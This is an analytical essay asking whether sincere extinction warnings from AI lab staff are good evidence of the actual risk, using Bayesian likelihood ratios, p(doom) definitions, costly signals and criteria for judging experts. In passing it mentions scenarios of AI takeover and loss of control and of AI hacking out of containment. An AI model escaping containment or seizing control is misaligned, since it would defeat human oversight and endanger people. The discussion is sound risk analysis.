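# Are sincere beliefs about risk inside AI labs good evidence of the actual risk?

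## What people at AI labs say about the risk, and what makes a belief evidence

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems say that later versions of those systems could kill everyone. They work at a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and some of them have given this warning for years in interviews, open letters and resignation notes. In September 2026 the warning reached a mass audience, and much of the argument that followed was about whether the speakers meant it. Their sincerity doesn't settle how much weight other people should give their belief. Insiders, meaning current and former employees and leaders of these companies, may sincerely believe the warning and still be poor judges of the danger, or they may be the best judges available.

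### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this could happen by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers speak soberly to the press but admit in private that they are afraid. He thought neither company was acting responsibly, because both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken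 in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but continued because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within a day. Alignment science is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, a qualification that many retellings dropped but that appears in the fullest text of his posts, in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He worries about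 superintelligence that arises when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A colleague, Samuel Marks, also backed Coxon and wrote that concern generally rises with seniority.

Coxon's most quoted sentence reports what other people think. It includes no mechanism and no probability, only the word "could". Hubinger confirmed the report and added his own figure, which The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly described as a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Coxon did not claim to be disclosing anything secret. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he told interviewers to look at the chief executives' public statements. So in September the public mostly learned that people held this belief, and got little new material for checking whether it is correct.

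Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views of the post by 10 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with posts about earlier departures. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to the public having already soured on data centres, and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the larger audience doesn't make Coxon more or less credible than Leike or Sharma.

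### "They are lying" and "then it must be true"

Some people responded that the researchers did not mean what they said. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that many people read Hubinger's post as a blunder or as deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Other critics suspected a bid for regulation that would protect the largest firms from competition. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke describes another argument, that anyone who truly believed this would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

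Others had the opposite reaction, taking the researchers at their word and turning straight to the danger. Few people wrote outright that the warnings must therefore be true, and the inference was usually softer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* argued that because lab staff see models that the public has not seen, it "seems reckless not to take them seriously", but granted that nobody outside could validate such vague warnings. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, treated the endorsement from inside the company as what mattered. The commentator Andrew Doyle stressed that Coxon had worked "at the coalface". He went on to call Coxon's account of how worried the industry is almost certainly correct, which is a much smaller claim than that the industry is right to worry.

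These two camps disagree about whether the researchers are honest, but both seem to assume that settling this would more or less settle how large the danger is. Some commentators did not share that assumption. Goedecke argues at length that the fear is genuine, citing two decades of published writing on the subject, but reports being conflicted about the risk itself because the scenario still seems too silly to credit. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suspects that an ideology of technological salvation is behind the companies' choices. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the labs, addressed the risk itself. He sees serious risks in cyberattacks and disinformation, but told reporters that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction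 warning as the Pentagon rejects it* set that remark beside one from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and thought 10% a not unreasonable estimate.

A researcher's statement about AI risk raises three separate questions. The first is sincerity, or whether the researcher believes what they say. The second is accuracy, or whether the belief is correct. The third is evidential value, or how far the mere fact that the researcher holds the belief should shift the estimate of someone who does not already share it.

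Whether a belief is sincere, whether it is accurate and whether it is good evidence are separate questions. A company might exaggerate a real danger to impress investors, so proving that its warnings were marketing would not prove that the danger was absent. Less obviously, a belief can be accurate without being evidence. Someone who sincerely expects rain every morning will be right on rainy days, but a neighbour who knows the habit learns nothing about the weather by asking.

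### What a stated 10% is a probability of

People in the field share their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term has no fixed definition. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of its possible meanings: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after somebody builds AI of human-level generality, or soon after somebody builds superintelligence. The last two are conditional, so a person who doubts that anyone will build such AI soon can give a high figure for them and a low one for the coming decade.

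People who give a p(doom) can differ in the outcome they mean as well as the date. A commenter under King's post imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both expect humanity to lose control of its future to AI, and neither is much concerned that AI will kill everyone. Only Alice counts the loss of control as doom, so they appear to disagree even though they expect the same outcome. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can also give the same figure when one means the death of everyone and the other means a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and most people live well.

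Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published a breakdown of his risk estimates in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out. He gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most humans die from any cause within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He put the chance of any AI takeover, deadly or not, at 22%, and the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years at 46%. Any of these four figures could be called his p(doom), so the number reported could vary about fourfold depending on the outcome chosen, even if his beliefs stayed the same.

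Hubinger's figure is unusually clear by this standard, since it refers to all humans, covers a decade and is unconditional. Most of the figures the press printed beside it are less specific. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may or may not involve extinction. According to NDTV, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said at Oxford in May 2026 that there are plausible scenarios with a "non-zero chance" of everyone dying. Even someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could agree with that.

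People may also not hold these numbers very firmly. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome resulting from humans losing control of AI systems. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should not exceed the first. The gap suggests that the wording of the question affected the answers. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes the compatible point that someone's willingness to give a probability in a survey is little evidence that the outcome has a stable place in their thinking.

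### Why one outcome cannot check the number

For a make of aircraft engine, the actual risk of failure is close to a frequency, which can be estimated by running many engines for many hours and counting the failures. Human extinction can happen at most once, and there is no series of similar planets to count. A more usable meaning of "actual risk" here is the probability that the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked it out correctly. Defining the risk by the eventual outcome would make it either 0 or 100%, which doesn't help someone who has to decide now. Under the evidence-based definition, a person can be badly wrong about the risk even if the catastrophe never comes, much as a driver who gets home safely may have misjudged the danger of driving drunk.

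A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked over many days. It should have rained on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. A forecast of human extinction concerns a single event, which allows almost no such check. If humanity is still here in September 2036, someone who had put the chance of extinction by then at 10% will have given survival a 90% chance, and someone who had said 1% will have given it 99%. Survival would favour the lower figure by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. It would count much more heavily against someone who had said 90%, favouring the 1% forecast by 99 to 10. Extinction would favour the 10% forecast over the 1% forecast by ten to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

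This is what The Next Web meant when it wrote that subjective probabilities on unprecedented events "are not measurements". Axios noted in its article on the extinction debate that a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But the numbers can still be informative. One commenter under King's post complained that such guesses are good to within a factor of ten at best, which would make nearly any of them compatible with any level of risk. Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times lower is 1 to 90, about 1%, and ten times higher is 10 to 9, a little over 50%. That range is very wide, but it still conflicts with the view of researchers who put the risk at effectively zero.

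### When a belief counts as evidence

Outsiders who can't check a risk estimate against the outcome can still ask what someone's belief in it is evidence of. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A fever is evidence of flu because people with flu have fevers more often than people without it. If both groups had fevers equally often, a fever wouldn't help a doctor diagnose flu, however accurately it was measured.

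Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion. Start with the prior odds, the odds one would give the claim before learning the new evidence, and multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A simplified example has two possible worlds: a high-risk one, where building superintelligence with anything like present methods is likely to end in catastrophe, and a low-risk one, where it is unlikely to. An outsider starts with a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) of living in the high-risk world, then learns that many lab employees are sincerely worried.

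Suppose staff would be worried in 90% of high-risk worlds and 60% of low-risk ones. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 19 and the probability to 1.5/20.5, about 7%. If staff would instead be worried in only 10% of low-risk worlds, the ratio is 9, the odds become 9 to 19, and the probability rises to 9/28, about 32%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

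| Chance of worried staff in a high-risk world | Chance of worried staff in a low-risk world | Likelihood ratio | A 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 7% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | about 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | about 32% |

The results are probabilities of living in the high-risk world. Turning them into a p(doom) also requires the chance of catastrophe in each world. If that chance were 50% in the high-risk world and 1% in the low-risk one, the outsider's p(doom) would start at about 3.5%. It would rise to about 4.6% with the ratio of 1.5 and to about 17% with the ratio of 9.

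Every employee in the table is sincere, from the top row to the bottom. Sincerity has only a limited effect on the calculation. If the warnings were advertising, a company that profits from them would publish them whether or not the danger was real, and the ratio would be near 1. Showing that staff mean what they say rules out this reason for a ratio near 1, but not the others. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the second column, the share of staff who would be alarmed even without a grave danger. That share is much harder to estimate than it is to accept that people close to a grave danger would tend to be alarmed by it, and neither of the September reactions included much about it.

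If worry is common among lab staff whether the risk is high or low, its absence is much stronger evidence than its presence. With staff worried in 90% of high-risk worlds and 60% of low-risk ones, they would be calm in 10% and 40% respectively, so calm would be four times as probable if the risk were low. An outsider who had put the probability of high risk at 5% and then found the staff calm should lower it to about 1.3%.

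Someone who has read the published arguments for AI catastrophe and put its probability at 5% has already taken those arguments into account. If lab staff are worried only because the same arguments persuaded them, their worry adds some evidence about how technically skilled readers respond to the arguments, but little else. Their worry is stronger evidence if it rests on something outsiders lack, such as experience with unreleased models.

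Four things could bring the ratio close to 1 even if everyone is honest. The first is selection. If people who already fear AI are the ones who seek jobs at the labs, the staff will be worried whether the actual risk is high or low. The second is motive. People may believe in the danger partly because it makes their work feel momentous or their employer's haste seem necessary, without noticing that influence. The third is conformity. Staff may adopt the view from one another, so that a thousand worried employees provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. The fourth is a lack of relevant knowledge. Training today's models may teach people little about how a superintelligence would behave, in which case their beliefs would be the same whether the risk was high or low.

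## The view that the warnings are marketing, and the evidence that they are sincere

Many critics think AI companies would publish extinction warnings whether or not the danger was real. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger, lists three ways critics say the companies profit from fear. A warning might advertise how powerful the product is, distract people from the harm AI already does, or lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Alexander thinks all three explanations are clearly false.

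### How a warning could pay

The most careful version of the advertising argument comes from Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. AI is extremely expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, so the companies have to convince investors that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. Warning that AI could end civilisation implies that it is that powerful. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but he thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that Coxon's and Amodei's warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Unlike other critics, who accuse somebody of lying, Serazio makes a claim about the warnings' effect, which could be the same whatever the speaker believes.

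Paid advertising seems to work differently from the warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, so more fear seems unlikely to win over ordinary customers. His argument is most plausible for investors, who may be willing to fund a powerful technology even if it frightens everyone else.

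*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Faine Greenwood, 2026) makes the distraction argument with an analogy. Governments ignore the engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets, and the money goes to recent graduates and drone bloggers worried about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The graduates and bloggers believe in the dogs, so Greenwood's complaint doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest either. *Big AI to humanity* (Matthew Butterick, 2026) similarly calls the popular extinction scenarios "a vessel for fear" that does not point to realistic changes in policy. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, so he has his own reasons for wanting attention on present harms, though he also finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of containment. Goedecke answers this kind of argument by saying that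 people can worry about more than one risk at once. Neither side has settled the empirical question of whether they do in practice, when newspapers and legislatures have limited time.

Regulatory capture happens when firms turn rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. A safety audit, for example, may cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large company, which can afford it far more easily. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of fear-mongering as a strategy for regulatory capture, and blamed it for a wave of state bills that he said were hurting start-ups. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* argues that powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules especially easily. A warning can also help a company against rivals that give their models away. The paper *Open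 (For Business)*, quoted in a reader's comment on Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), argues that OpenAI benefits from calling the open release of powerful models dangerous, because the claim makes its own models sound powerful and its concentration of resources look like scientific progress.

Matthew Petti argues in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies. This could happen even if every frightened person were honest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this general pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because the bans were good for business. Learning that bootleggers benefited would not have shown that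 the Baptists were lying, or that they were right about alcohol.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander begins with people who have nothing to sell. He cites a large survey of mostly academic AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, given for work on deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If academics share the fear, it can't be mainly an attempt to raise a company's share price.

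Some of Alexander's examples have closer ties to AI companies than he suggests. He says Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until resigning in 2023 to warn about AI. He also counts Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, among those who left. But according to Goedecke, Christiano rejoined OpenAI in September 2026, citing a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Bengio and the academics are better examples, but their sincerity doesn't show that a particular company's warning is sincere, since a company could repeat an academic's honest worry just because it was useful.

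Alexander also says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. If so, that is a good reply to the charge of marketing, but it makes it harder to treat insiders as special witnesses. If working at a lab doesn't change how worried people are, what they see there may not add much evidence of risk.

He then turns to what company leaders said before they ran companies. Dario Amodei took part in a discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, and others. The 62-page record is dated 27 October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said in a podcast interview that its safety team was so far just himself and Christiano. He was already worried that companies would race one another and neglect safety,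 and he hoped they could be made to cooperate.

That same year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of a presentation to OpenAI's executives in which Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that might eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The presentation is better evidence of sincerity than a press interview, since it was made to colleagues and could hardly have been an advertisement to investors. However, the account relies on Hedley's memory of the meeting nine years later.

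Lovely also collected early statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, and the only downside he named in a September 2024 essay was changes to the labour market. Lovely thinks Altman was sincere in 2015 and later came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that Altman's views may have changed as the technology developed. A less charitable reader could suppose that fear helped Altman attract money and engineers to a new laboratory and stopped being useful once he had them. Amodei's participation in the 2013 discussion is harder to explain that way, because he had no laboratory to promote.

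Yudkowsky has been publishing papers since at least 2008 on the possibility that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Goedecke cites this history to argue that people who hold this view have earned "the right to be treated as sincere". The history shows that no company's marketing department invented the idea, but it is weaker evidence that any particular employee is sincere. Goedecke uses "AI researcher" and "rationalist" as near-synonyms for someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, so the argument covers both Yudkowsky, who does not run a lab, and engineers who may have joined one last year for the salary.

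Alexander's last point is that these would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. A company that tells the public its product may kill them gives governments a reason to restrict it and customers a reason to avoid it. Lovely tested the idea in 2024 by looking at what the heads of the most valuable technology companies had said. If fear of AI was good for business, they should have been spreading it. Elon Musk was the only current head he found who had said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Jeff Bezos called the fear overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

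The industry's political spending supports the same conclusion. Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a fund that has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres. In *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Yildirim (2026) reported that Brockman was withdrawing his support after an intense backlash. An executive who hoped to profit from strict rules would be unlikely to fund a campaign against candidates who want them.

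This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but Sacks accused Anthropic specifically, and Anthropic could benefit from a warning that hurt Nvidia or Meta. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, is more relevant to his accusation because its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts most start-ups. A large company might still prefer a mild law that it already complies with to a harsher one later. The critics have interests too. Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", but grants that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. Anyone who dismisses claims because somebody profits from them would have to dismiss both sides.

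### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Talk is cheap, so people look for costly signals, which are acts that would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief they express. In an example that the economist Michael Spence analysed in 1973, employers can learn about a worker's ability from a degree if less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth getting. For a warning about AI, let G be what the speaker gains from being believed, such as attention or a new career. Let C be the cost of the act, and V the value that a true believer puts on getting the warning out. The act separates believers from pretenders when

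G < C < G + V

A pretender would then lose by it, and a believer would still think it worthwhile.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, which quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (AI that matches people across the board). OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, promising never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and in a June 2024 *New York Times* story carried by the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME put it at about $2 million, the figure Alexander repeats.

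Kokotajlo did not lose the money. After press reports about the clause, OpenAI told former employees on 23 May 2024 that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). His refusal to sign is still a strong signal, because he had good reason at the time to expect a large loss. It shows most directly that he put a very high value on being free to criticise OpenAI. He now gives about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, but someone who thought the chance was 5%, or who was just angry at a secretive employer, might have made the same choice.

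Coxon's financial sacrifice is harder to estimate. He told Axios that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their stock vests, and that he left after four. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could benefit if alarming talk raises the value of AI companies generally.

Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but neither Coxon nor Anthropic has published a figure. Quartz reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Six months at that rate would come to about $750,000, though Anthropic may pay differently and a pretraining researcher may earn more than the average. A loss in the millions probably has to include stock that Coxon would have earned by staying for years, and everyone who leaves a well-paid job gives up future pay. The timing is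 more telling, because someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months, until November, collected the first shares and then posted the same thread. Coxon had little reason to expect an audience many times larger than earlier resignations had drawn, which weakens the cynical reply that the weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing were the best time to get attention.

Hubinger's post is less useful as a signal of sincerity, because people disagree about whether he risked anything by writing it. Shortly before that listing, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He risked his job and his shares if this hurt the company, but it may have helped if Serazio is right about investors.

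### Why people who believe it keep building

A common objection is that nobody who really believed the warnings would keep building the technology. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) recounts that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep going. Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that a natural reaction to people who sincerely believe the warnings and still build at full speed is to ask whether they are "some kind of death cult". In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

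The usual reason for building AI despite fearing it is that someone worse would otherwise build it. Goedecke explains that many researchers expect the first AI capable of improving itself to pull far ahead of all the others, which would let its makers stop every rival project. Many also think that only a well-aligned superintelligence can protect humanity in the long run. Someone who holds these views and fears AI might feel obliged to build it first. Buterin attributes a version of this plan to Alexander, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

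Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company wins the AI race and 20% if a careless one does. Working for the careful company looks worthwhile, even though a 10% chance is horrifying. But if joining the race makes everyone hurry, and raises the two chances to 25% and 35%, the researcher may have made things worse. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and his critics is about this effect on the race, and Buterin and Mowshowitz can argue their side without doubting that anyone is sincere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments or rivals to impose restraint, and who say they can't safely slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes.

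So continuing to build is only weak evidence of insincerity, because many believers would do it as well as cynics. Believers have resigned in protest, stayed on and, in Christiano's case, come back, so it is hard to tell from a decision to stay what an employee believes. The argument about worse rivals is also very convenient for those who stay, and may be partly self-justification. Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China could help to justify pressing ahead.

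### How much proof of sincerity is worth

The evidence of sincerity is strong for many named people. Amodei discussed the danger before he had anything to sell, and Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned. Lovely quotes an employee at a leading lab who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". Company statements deserve less trust, since lawyers and investors influence them and the people in charge may disagree with each other. Brockman was funding campaigns against stricter regulation while other leaders were asking for outside restraint, so it is hard to say what OpenAI as a company believes.

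The outsider in the earlier example starts with a 5% probability of living in a high-risk world. Suppose this person also thinks there is a 50% chance that the warnings are pure marketing, which would appear whatever the risk. If sincere staff would give warnings in 90% of high-risk worlds and 60% of low-risk ones, the overall chance of seeing warnings is 95% in a high-risk world and 80% in a low-risk one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the warnings raise the outsider's 5% to about 6%. Conclusive proof that the staff are sincere would raise it to about 7%. If sincere staff would instead give warnings in only 10% of low-risk worlds, the same proof would raise the outsider's probability from about 8% to about 32%. Old transcripts and forfeited equity may be evidence of sincerity, but they can't show whether 60% or 10% is closer to the truth.

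Sincere people may also have little new to report. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered an open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise in 2024, and the press story about it. His only specific complaint in the story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that agreements the employees had signed might have kept them from saying more.

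Serazio's argument still applies even if every speaker is honest. A lab may employ both frightened people and calm ones, and investors, journalists and the company influence which of them the public hears. If frightening statements bring in money or readers, the frightened people will get more attention, and the public will overestimate how common their view is among the staff. But the best-documented influence on who speaks publicly worked in the opposite direction. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork gave departing employees a financial reason not to criticize the company, and Kokotajlo had about $1.7 million at stake.

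## The case for treating insiders' beliefs as strong evidence

An outsider who accepts that lab staff mean what they say will naturally go on to believe them. People take the word of honest doctors and pilots every day without checking it. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, think that a speaker's assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. The philosopher Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that a hearer can easily lose this reason. In his example, someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a man describing the make and colour of each passing car. The descriptions seem believable until the listener opens their eyes and sees that the man is blindfolded.

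The case for trusting insiders is that they have evidence outsiders lack. They use models that nobody else has used, and they know which safety measures have failed. An outsider who can't follow an insider's reasoning may still do well to believe them about things the insider can observe.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how someone who can't judge a subject directly could reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. An outsider faces this problem when reading Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% alongside Gary Marcus's remark that he knows of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. Goldman suggests looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and biases, and track records, and at whether other experts agree with them.

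A novice who can't tell whether a technical premise is true can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise, though he warns that a practised debater can fake it. The sign helps little with AI risk, because worried and sceptical researchers have answered each other's objections for years and both sides still have replies. People outside the labs, such as Yudkowsky, also developed many of the arguments for worrying. If those arguments are good, we have reason to accept them no matter who repeats them.

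Agreement looks more promising. Marks backed Coxon's warning, and according to Lichtenberg a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate". More than 1,200 lab employees had already signed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition for ways to slow AI development. But Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show that a second believer does not always add evidence. If H is the claim and X and Y are two experts, Y's agreement with X adds something only when

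P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, an outsider who has heard X learns nothing more from Y's agreement. Y needs an independent way of forming the belief that might have caught X's mistake, such as a separate experiment. Researchers who test different models at different companies may have one. Marks and Benton were also partly confirming Coxon's account of what their colleagues believe, which they are much better placed to know than whether those colleagues are right.

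Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, since a qualification means that established experts found someone competent. A research job at OpenAI or Anthropic is hard to get and is good evidence of skill at building or studying models, but it is weaker evidence of skill at predicting what a superintelligence would do, because the people hiring have never seen one.

The strongest reason to trust insiders' warnings seems to be that they run against the insiders' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. By the same pattern, people who make their living from AI should tend to find it safe, so when they call it deadly, an outsider has some reason to think that the evidence overcame their bias. The argument is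 weaker if fear also pays, as Serazio suspects, or if a warning opens a new career. Gizmodo reported that Coxon was considering independent commentary or a job at an auditing or transparency agency.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can get. Most people today can't check a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An expert who keeps passing tests like that must know something about the subject. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, but insiders also predict when models will gain particular abilities, and outsiders can score those predictions. A good score would be a reason to trust insiders about abilities, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction.

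### Statements against interest

American courts generally exclude second-hand reports of what an absent person said. They make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, explained that the exception assumes people don't make statements that would damage themselves unless the statements are true.

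In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must apply this test to each remark separately. Suppose a man tells the police that he drove the getaway car and that his cousin planned the robbery. The first remark could send him to prison, but the second might get him a lighter sentence, so only the first deserves extra trust.

Hubinger's admission in his post that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is more credible than his estimate of more than 10%, which some investors might even find attractive. Coxon's most credible remark may be his statement to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. It helped the company and was inconvenient for him, since he had just resigned in protest.

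A deeper problem with applying the rule to AI risk is that courts treat a sincere statement as probably true. This is reasonable for a confession, since someone who believes he drove the getaway car is rarely mistaken. Hubinger is similarly unlikely to be wrong about whether his own company has a plan, but he could easily be wrong about the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, no matter how much giving a figure hurt his interests.

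### What insiders know first, and for how long

Insiders may have better information than outsiders, just as an eyewitness with ordinary judgement can know more about a crime than a brilliant detective who wasn't there. This could be true even if the philosopher Mizrahi is right to doubt, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts deserve much deference. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases.

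Lab staff know some things about models that nobody outside can use. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives two examples from 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic's staff could have known both facts before the announcements.

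Insiders can also compare progress with what their companies expected. People at the labs told Axios that the technology was improving faster than they had thought possible, but an outsider who hasn't seen the earlier internal forecasts can't tell how large the surprise was. Staff know the real state of the plans as well. Marks wrote that "insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Nolan notes that Pachocki had just published a version of this idea, so the new information was that Marks seemed to have little confidence that it amounted to a plan.

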